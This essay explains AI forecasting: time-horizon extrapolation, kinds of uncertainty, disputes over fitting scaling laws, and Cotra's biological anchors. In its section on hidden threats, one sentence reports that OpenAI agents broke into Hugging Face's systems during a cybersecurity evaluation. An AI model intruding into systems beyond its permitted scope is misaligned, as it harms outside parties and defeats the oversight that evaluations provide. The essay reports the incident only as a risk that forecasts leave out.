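# Model multiplicity and robustness in forecasts of advanced AI

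## Forecasting models, their assumptions and their possible errors

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and what will happen once they do. This event has no precedent, so forecasters cannot base their estimates on how often it happened in the past. They instead use forecasting models, which are equations, statistical fits or computer simulations that turn data and assumptions into a date or a probability. Often several models fit the evidence about equally well but give different dates, a situation called model multiplicity. A date from a single model may therefore depend more on the choice of model than on the evidence.

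AI researchers also use the word "model" for a trained system such as GPT-5. The two meanings are easier to keep apart if we say "AI system" for the thing people forecast and "forecasting model" for the equation they forecast with.

### A small example

The simplest forecasting model has a quantity, a growth rate and a threshold. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, supplied a quantity that many forecasters now use, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. To measure it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, they timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. An AI system usually finishes much faster than a person would, as one of the paper's main authors stressed in a later note for METR, so a five-hour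 horizon does not mean that it can work alone for five hours.

In late November 2025 the leading AI system on this measure was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Kwa and colleagues had found that the frontier horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019. For a threshold, take 167 hours, one month of full-time work. If *H₀* is the present horizon, *H\** the threshold and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

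$$T = d \times \log_2(H^*/H_0)$$

Going from 5 hours to 167 is a 33-fold increase, or about 5.1 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 35 months, so the date is autumn 2028.

METR's extrapolation of the long-run trend gave 2030 for the same threshold. Part of the gap arises because the small example starts from Opus 4.5, while METR's extrapolation starts from the trend line. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research institute RAND, that Opus 4.5 lay above that line. The two dates therefore differ by more than a year without any disagreement about how AI progress works.

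*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* makes a real forecast from the same inputs. The forecaster started from a five-hour time horizon and a little under two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth looked faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that by November 2026 AI systems could finish tasks of about a working week. That is roughly the forecaster's 80th percentile, though METR had since added much longer tasks to its suite and the two figures are not strictly comparable.

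### Three kinds of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a forecasting model whose form the forecaster takes as given. In the small example, those numbers are the starting horizon and the doubling time. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The forecast reaches the working-month threshold in late summer 2029 if it starts from the low end and in late summer 2027 if it starts from the high end. Keeping the five-hour start and shortening the doubling time to four months also gives summer 2027.

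METR computed that wide interval by resampling its tasks, so it accounts for chance in which tasks were included but not for a bias shared by all the long tasks. Estimated human times could introduce such a bias. At the start of 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

Forecasters commonly handle parameter uncertainty by simulation. They give each parameter a range, draw values at random, compute the answer, repeat this thousands of times and report the interval that contains, say, 90% of the results. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses this method to forecast how many large AI systems developers will have trained by 2028. For the share of training computation that goes to the largest AI system, historical values ran from 0.1 in 2024 to 0.46 in 2020, so the forecasters drew from a wider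 range, 0.05 to 0.5. They acknowledge that they often had only six data points to calibrate an interval. Simulations like this vary the parameter values but use the same equations in every run, so the interval does not widen to account for anything important the equations leave out.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which variables belong in a model's equations and how those variables connect. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months. The horizon then reaches a working month after 29 months, instead of 35 with a constant doubling time, and a working year of about 2,000 hours after 42 months instead of 60. Within 70 months it passes every finite length, which cannot happen under any constant doubling time, so a forecast that only samples different constant doubling times leaves this possibility out.

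Some evidence suggests that growth rates do shift in this way. METR staff spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its AI systems on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If that is right, the growth rate depends on how capable AI already is, and a model with a fixed growth rate has the wrong form. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

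The distinction between parameters and structure is not sharp. A modeller can turn a structural question into a parameter to vary, for example by adding a number that sets how fast the doubling time shrinks. This is good practice, but it works only for alternatives somebody has thought of.

Out-of-model error is the chance that events follow a path the forecasting model cannot represent. In the small example, the horizon can only rise. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of another "AI winter", a long lull in progress: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. An equation with one growth rate cannot represent a lull from any of these causes.

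Progress can also be faster than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a variant of the time horizon in which the AI system must answer without first writing out its reasoning. With data up to April 2026, its authors had made a median forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and they estimated its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the system had nearly exhausted their tasks. The error alone does not show whether the doubling time was wrong, the growth had another shape, or OpenAI built Astra in a way that broke with the earlier series.

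Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability is the probability of the event given that the argument behind the calculation is sound, and they give a formula that accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed. They also consider the usual distinction between parameters and models too crude. In estimating the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the positions, speeds and masses are parameters, whether to include the other planets is a modelling decision, and whether to use Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity is a choice of theory. People can also make mistakes in the calculation itself. This is a concern in AI forecasting because Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or check them for coding errors.

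### Families of forecasting model

Most published dates come from six families of method.

- Scaling laws are fitted equations that relate an AI system's error or performance to the computation, size and training data that went into it.
- Comparisons with biological computation look for the year in which developers will command as much computing power as some estimate for the human brain, which is how Ajeya Cotra arrived at a median of about 2050 in 2020.
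- Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the time horizon, on the premise that nothing will break it.
- Simulations of AI research, such as the one Tom Davidson published in 2023, include a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the work that produces better AI systems.
- Economic models trace what automation does to output, wages or investment, and one of them, GATE, joins a forecast of AI capabilities to a model of the whole economy.
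- Surveys and prediction markets collect people's judgements and usually leave open what equations, if any, those people had in mind.

These families of forecasts influence one another. A simulation of AI research may start from METR's time horizons, and a survey respondent may have read the simulation. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them err in the same direction. Three forecasts that agree are therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements that agree.

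### Three targets

Two forecasts can differ by decades without contradicting each other if they predict different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three targets. A capability exists once some AI system has it, even if only inside the company that built it. It is deployed once people have built it into widely used products or ways of working. It affects society once it measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

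The length of the gaps between the stages is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither case is strong evidence, because signing up for a chatbot is far easier than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, and a capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, could perhaps help with its own installation.

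Forecasts of a single stage can also have different targets. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation, was 2116, although both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move such answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Forecasters who care only about capabilities also use the word "timelines" for different milestones, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time*, his review of the forecasts people revised after METR's visit to Anthropic. It helps to check that two forecasting models have the same target before comparing them.

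### Robust and fragile conclusions

A conclusion is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to the forecasting model, and fragile if it does not. One model can support both robust and fragile conclusions. In the small example above, AI systems reach a time horizon of a working month before 2035 under every variant, but not every variant gives 2028 as the year. A ban on large training runs, which none of the variants includes, would overturn both conclusions, so a conclusion can be shown to be robust only across the models that have been tried.

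METR's note contains an example of an uncertainty that hardly affects the result and one that affects it greatly. Whether GPT-2, the oldest AI system in the series, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds hardly changes the slope of the trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. This changes only the data, which is a milder test than changing the equation. By contrast, the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder. Plausible values for this parameter put the first AI system able to fully automate an AI company's coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data with which to choose among them.

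Sarma and colleagues rate common forecasting signals on a similar principle. They give high ratings to the growth of computing power and to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, which appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. They give specific dates a low rating. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it is. Robustness in general does not guarantee accuracy either, since models that share a false premise will agree with one another.

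### Two kinds of hidden threat

A forecasting model can depend on an assumption that fails without its users noticing, and it can leave out a danger to people because it has no variable for it.

The assumption that benchmark results can stand in for real work may not hold. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but that AI systems remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For instance, METR had asked the systems to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

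In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist. The gap does not imply stagnation, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam's figures still leave a large discrepancy that more benchmark data of the same kind could not have exposed.

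The other kind of threat would remain even if the forecast were accurate to the month. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a cybersecurity evaluation the previous month. The equation in the small example includes the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, but not what the system does while completing them or whom it affects. Sarma and colleagues argue that AI systems may become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before they meet any definition of AGI, so a government that prepares for the AGI date could be late even with a perfect forecast of it. A single event can also involve both kinds of threat. A serious enough incident might lead governments to restrict training, which would also make the growth rate in the equation wrong.

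Replacing one forecasting model with another may expose a false assumption but still miss a danger that neither model has a variable for. It may also move a forecast date by ten years without giving anyone a reason to act differently. Researchers have applied rival models to the same questions about scaling, brain comparisons, time horizons, automated research and economic growth. Comparing their results can show, case by case, when changing the model changes the conclusion.

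## Scaling laws: one regularity, several equations

Scaling laws make a good first case because two groups fitted them to similar data and gave developers conflicting advice. The later group then trained a large AI system to test its advice.

### The loss equation

AI systems such as GPT-5 are first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the system takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 13.5%.

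Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss at the end of pretraining with this equation:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the AI system, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always guess the next word. *A/N^α* is the extra loss from the system's limited size, and *B/D^β* is the extra loss from its limited training data. With *α* at 0.35, each doubling of the size removes about a fifth of the remaining size term. In this equation, returns therefore diminish at every scale, and no amount of computation takes the loss below *E*.

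Training a system of size *N* on an amount of data *D* takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed number of operations *C* has to trade size against data. The size that minimises the loss grows as *C^a*, with *a* = *β*/(*α* + *β*), and the best amount of data grows as *C^(1−a)*. If size and data have equal exponents in the loss equation, *a* is 0.5.

### Two rules for the same budget

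Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had already estimated *a* in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using systems of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They got 0.73 for size, which leaves 0.27 for data. They advised training very large systems on relatively little text and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Developers then built larger and larger systems while keeping the data at around 300 billion tokens.

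Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 systems, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They found the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation, varied the system's size within each of nine fixed computation budgets, and fitted the equation above to all the results. The three methods gave exponents for size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.

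Suppose a developer has trained a system with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and now has 100 times the computation. Under the Kaplan rule, the size grows by a factor of 100^0.73, or about 29, and the data by 3.5, giving 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens, or 2.4 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, named after the system that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it, both grow tenfold, to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and the ratio stays at 20. After another hundredfold increase in computation, the recommended sizes differ by a factor of eight.

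The test extrapolated far beyond the fixed-budget runs, which had stopped at 3 × 10²¹ operations. Chinchilla used about 190 times as many, the same budget as an earlier system, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. Forecasts of AI rarely get such a direct out-of-sample test, but this one was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer training algorithm and a slightly different mix of data, and the group had no runs at scales in between.

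### Why the rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed the earlier group's results. The learning rate sets how much the system adjusts at each training step, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. The earlier group had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, which made training on little data look worse than it was.

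Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs on two datasets. They reproduced the Kaplan result, then changed one thing at a time. They started from 0.88, the exponent Kaplan's group had before a correction for batch size (the amount of text per training step) lowered it to 0.73. R² measures how closely the fitted line follows the data, with 1 as a perfect fit.

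| Change, added to those above it | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup for small systems | 0.603 | 0.602 | 0.993–0.994 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.998–0.999 |
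| Tune the training settings to each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.997–0.998 |

The last layer turns the system's internal state into probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the computation by about 10% for the larger systems and about 90% for the smallest, which changes the slope of the line. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's group made it so long that a small system could reach its best stopping point before warmup ended. The learning-rate schedule, which was the explanation originally suspected, had little effect.

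A close fit is not enough to trust a forecasting model. Every R² in the table is close to 1, yet the exponents range from 0.50 to 0.86. One fit with an R² of 0.999 gave an exponent of 0.835, which would misallocate most of any additional computation.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed the Chinchilla equation was true and worked out what Kaplan's group would have measured. That group had left out embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into numbers, and had worked at small scale, where the table is a large share of the system (half, if the system has about 10 million other parameters). The simulated Kaplan study gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used.

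The two reconciliations agree that how parameters were counted was part of the problem, but disagree on how large a part. In the table above, changes to the training settings account for more than half of the movement. Pearce and Song found that such changes had little effect, though they tried them only on systems with under 5 million parameters. The two reconciliations also start from different Kaplan figures, 0.88 and 0.73, so some of the disagreement may come from the batch-size correction.

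### The refit

Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.46 when they fitted the equation directly, which they attributed to a slight bend in the data at high budgets. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a more mundane cause. Without access to the original data, they recovered 245 runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, excluded five outliers, and refitted the equation.

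| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293 |
| *α* | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| *β* | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| *a* = *β*/(*α* + *β*) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs when it should have summed them. The result was so small that it met the program's stopping condition too early. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded *β* to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

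The early stop also explains why the confidence interval was so narrow, running from 0.454 to 0.455. To get such an interval, researchers resample their runs many times, refit each sample and see how much the answers vary. The program barely moved from its starting values, so the answers hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a valid interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the original group probably had fewer than 500. The same table contained a warning sign, because the interval did not overlap the one for the fixed-budget method.

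The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with how its developers trained it, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The two equations also extrapolate differently. For a system with 100 times Chinchilla's size and 100 times its data, the original equation gives a loss of 1.75 and the refit gives 1.85. Under the refit, no system can have a loss below 1.82, so the original equation's forecast would be impossible.

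The predicted loss is less sensitive to the choice of rule. Under the refitted equation, the two 100-fold plans from the worked example give a loss of 2.15 for the Kaplan split and 2.13 for the Chinchilla split, a difference of about 1%, although the recommended model sizes differ almost threefold. Either rule would therefore have been adequate for forecasting the loss alone. The choice still matters to a developer, because the Chinchilla split reaches a loss of 2.15 with roughly a third less computation.

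### Equally good fits

The ambiguity remains even after fixing the program. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla equation to four published sets of training runs by the standard procedure, which improves a grid of starting guesses step by step and keeps the best result. It then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training computation, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on the dataset where they agreed most and 146 on the dataset where they agreed least.

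Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best available fit, by between 2% and 180% on these datasets. Better optimisation would narrow the spread but might not eliminate it. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of constants that both came within 1% of the best possible fit but still differed by a factor of 75. Model multiplicity can therefore arise even when the form of the equation stays the same, and it would affect a forecast that converts computation into a date. If training computation grew fourfold a year, a 14-fold difference would shift the date by about two years, and a 146-fold difference by about three and a half.

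Researchers also make many choices before they fit a scaling law, and they often don't report them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they often omitted details essential for reproducing their results. It also reports new fits in which different choices led to critically different results. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) highlights *(Mis)Fitting*'s findings that the fitting algorithm, the measure of error and the starting guess can each change the result.

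The form of the equation is open to question as well. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla equation with a rival that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

When *γ* = 1, this equation becomes the Chinchilla equation. On one large set of runs, the two had R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, so a forecaster could not have used R² to choose between them. When both were extrapolated to larger systems, the Chinchilla equation had about three times the error of the other. In the farthest extrapolation their errors were nearly equal, and in another variant of the fits the Chinchilla equation had the lower error at that distance.

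### Laws that bend

All these equations assume constant exponents. In a broken scaling law, the exponents change at some scale, so the curve on logarithmic axes looks like straight segments joined by bends. Pearce and Song derived a curve of this type. When they exclude embeddings from the size count, the exponent starts at about 0.76 for the smallest systems, rises slightly, then falls towards 0.51. A researcher who measures only the smaller systems sees a nearly straight line and extends it to larger ones.

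Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own laws would break down. Under their rule for efficient training, data grows as about *C*^0.27. But their equation for overfitting, which happens when a system learns its training text too specifically, requires data to grow as *C*^0.54. With enough compute, the efficiency rule therefore predicts a lower loss than so little data can deliver. They estimated that the conflict would arise at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and Gopher and Chinchilla were already near that point at 5.8 × 10²³. The conflict disappears under the Chinchilla rule because model size grows more slowly. The overfitting equation then requires data to grow only as *C*^0.37, while under the Chinchilla rule it grows as *C*^0.50.

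Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a mild bend: the optimal model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute budgets, so their rule may still recommend models that are too large. A piecewise law can describe such a bend once it appears in the data, but it is much less useful for predicting the next one, because training runs below a break give little information about where it will occur.

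### From loss to abilities

Most people outside AI companies want forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, not of their loss, and the two are only loosely linked. The refitted equation predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best score would be 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. The loss equation correctly predicted a lower loss for Chinchilla, the smaller system trained on more data, but nobody could have derived its MMLU score from the equation.

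A smooth improvement in accuracy per step can produce a jump in success on a whole task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Loss is also an average over all text, most of which is unrelated to any given task. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth gains in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

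In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on pretraining loss and task scores to see how often task performance follows a predictable trend. They found a close fit to a linear law, after a suitable transformation of the scores, in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. The 39% depends on which tasks earlier researchers happened to study, so it is not the chance that a given future ability will be predictable, but it is still a poor basis for assuming that one will be.

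The failures listed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) include abilities that appear abruptly, scores that get worse with scale, and scores that get worse and then recover. A better choice of metric removes some of this irregularity. In the 50-step task, the success rate per step improves smoothly even while the success rate for the whole task jumps. But that doesn't help someone who needs all 50 steps done, and some irregularity remains even with a carefully chosen metric.

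However, *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss does correspond to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even when the system's size and design change. This makes loss a useful measure within one research programme, but forecasters usually compare systems from different companies and years, whose training data differ. Even if the correspondence were stable, forecasters would know it only for losses already observed, and would have to extrapolate the curve to losses that no system has reached.

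### What happens after pretraining

The only inputs to the Chinchilla equation are model size, *N*, and the amount of training data, *D*. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let systems use more computation when answering, typically by writing out long reasoning first. Neither method changes *N* or *D*, so the equation gives the same forecast for two systems with the same pretraining, even if one has had months of further training and uses an hour of computation before answering. A pretraining law fitted in 2022 could not have shown the gains from these methods, however well it fitted. Some forecasters attribute the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 to these gains.

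The cost of running a system also affects how large developers make it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller system is cheaper to run. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a system with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations per token to run and about 6*N* to train. Running it has therefore used as much computation as training it once people have put three times as many tokens through it as it trained on. A forecaster who uses the Chinchilla rule to estimate the size of a company's next system from its training budget will probably guess too high.

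The equation also does not account for a limited supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a system with 10 trillion parameters would call for 216 trillion tokens of training data. Their own runs used less than one full pass through the data and did not test whether repeated or artificial text could make up for a shortage.

### What the regularity supports

Scaling laws are still well supported as descriptions of how loss falls with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed power laws over eight orders of magnitude in computation and six in model size. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. Their exponent for dividing the compute budget between model size and data was wrong, but loss did fall steadily. With properly tuned settings, Porian and colleagues also found losses fairly consistent with a power law that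 levels off. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice to grow model size and data together holds up under perturbations of the original analysis. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that have real predictive value.

Given this record, a company can reasonably predict that its present recipe, with ten times the computation, will reach a lower loss, and roughly how much lower. The record is also evidence that loss will not suddenly stop falling, at least while fresh data last. Extrapolating 300-fold is riskier, as the factor of 146 suggests. To predict when AI will gain some ability, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how fast computation will grow and a second forecasting model that links loss to the ability, and most of the uncertainty is in that link.

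## Biological anchors: six estimates that share one premise

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation an AI system needs before it can transform the economy, which scaling laws alone don't show. The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, so the computation that went into producing it might be a guide to what an AI system would need. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presents six versions of this comparison, which she called anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In her figures, the world economy's annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 30%.

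### From an amount of computation to a date

Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020, then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each later year. Training becomes affordable in the first year *t* for which

$$S(t) \times Q(t) \times G(t) \geq R$$

*S* is the money a developer will spend on the largest training run, *Q* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *G* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. If *G* is 4, a result that took 4 million operations in 2020 now takes 1 million. *R* is the requirement with 2020 algorithms.

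*Grokking Bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarizes the projections. The price of computation will halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run will double every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. Algorithmic efficiency will double every two to three years.

### The six anchors

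The requirement *R* is much harder to estimate, because people can reasonably disagree about what "training" the human brain involved. Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that the true requirement is close to that anchor's estimate.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
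| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized system that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A system with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with hours or days of experience at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
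| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the six | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors can be calculated by simple multiplication. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 10²⁴ in the billion seconds to age 32. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10²⁷, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. A correction described below raised the median to 10²⁸. For evolution, she assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, 10⁴ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, they would perform 10⁴¹ operations.

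The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they use a formula:

$$R = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of operations the system performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, which she put at about a thirtieth of *F*, or 3 × 10¹⁴. The last factor, *KP^α*, is the number of pieces of experience the system must learn from. She set *α* at about 0.8, based largely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. *H* is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. It is a property of the training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes the finished system.

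For the short-horizon anchor, the median *H* is 32 subjective seconds. A comment on Cotra's later update gives the report's median for the amount of experience as 22 trillion pieces. Then

$$R \approx 10^{16} \times 32 \times (2.2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7 \times 10^{30}$$

which is close to the 10³¹ she got by drawing each input from a range. Lengthening *H* to 8.8 hours, the medium-horizon median, multiplies the requirement by about 1,000, and lengthening it to a year multiplies it by a million. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

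### Several models on purpose

Cotra treated the choice of anchor as structural uncertainty, so she argued for a weight on each anchor and added up the weighted distributions rather than reporting the date from the one she found most convincing. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because developers might be able to avoid training on year-long episodes by using human feedback and breaking long tasks into parts. She gave the lifetime anchor the least because it implied that companies could already have trained a transformative system for a fraction of what they could afford.

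She applied that second argument to all six anchors. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ operations and did not produce transformative AI. She therefore assigned almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ and lowered the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon one.

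The 10% for "none of the six" is an allowance for out-of-model error, which few forecasts of AI include. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible. But it covers only the possibility that training needs more compute than every anchor predicts, in which case she assumed no transformative AI before 2100. The allowance does not cover errors in the projections of *S*, *Q* and *G*.

The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

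### What the anchors have in common

The anchors differ only in *R*, so they are less varied than the factor of 10¹³ between their medians suggests. Each one assumes that computation is the binding requirement, so that once a developer can afford enough of it, data, training environments and know-how will not delay development for long. Each then uses the same *S*, *Q* and *G* to get a date.

There were good reasons for the premise about computation. Many successful methods had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power, and scaling laws suggested steady returns from adding more. Epoch AI also argues in its summary that computation had grown enormously since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. Later measurements weaken this argument because they show that efficiency contributed almost as much to growth as physical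 computation did.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent relatively little time on the shared projections of prices, spending and efficiency, while the distribution for *R* spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that such core variables were single values when they should have been distributions. The forecast therefore expressed great uncertainty about the requirement but too little about how quickly developers would reach it.

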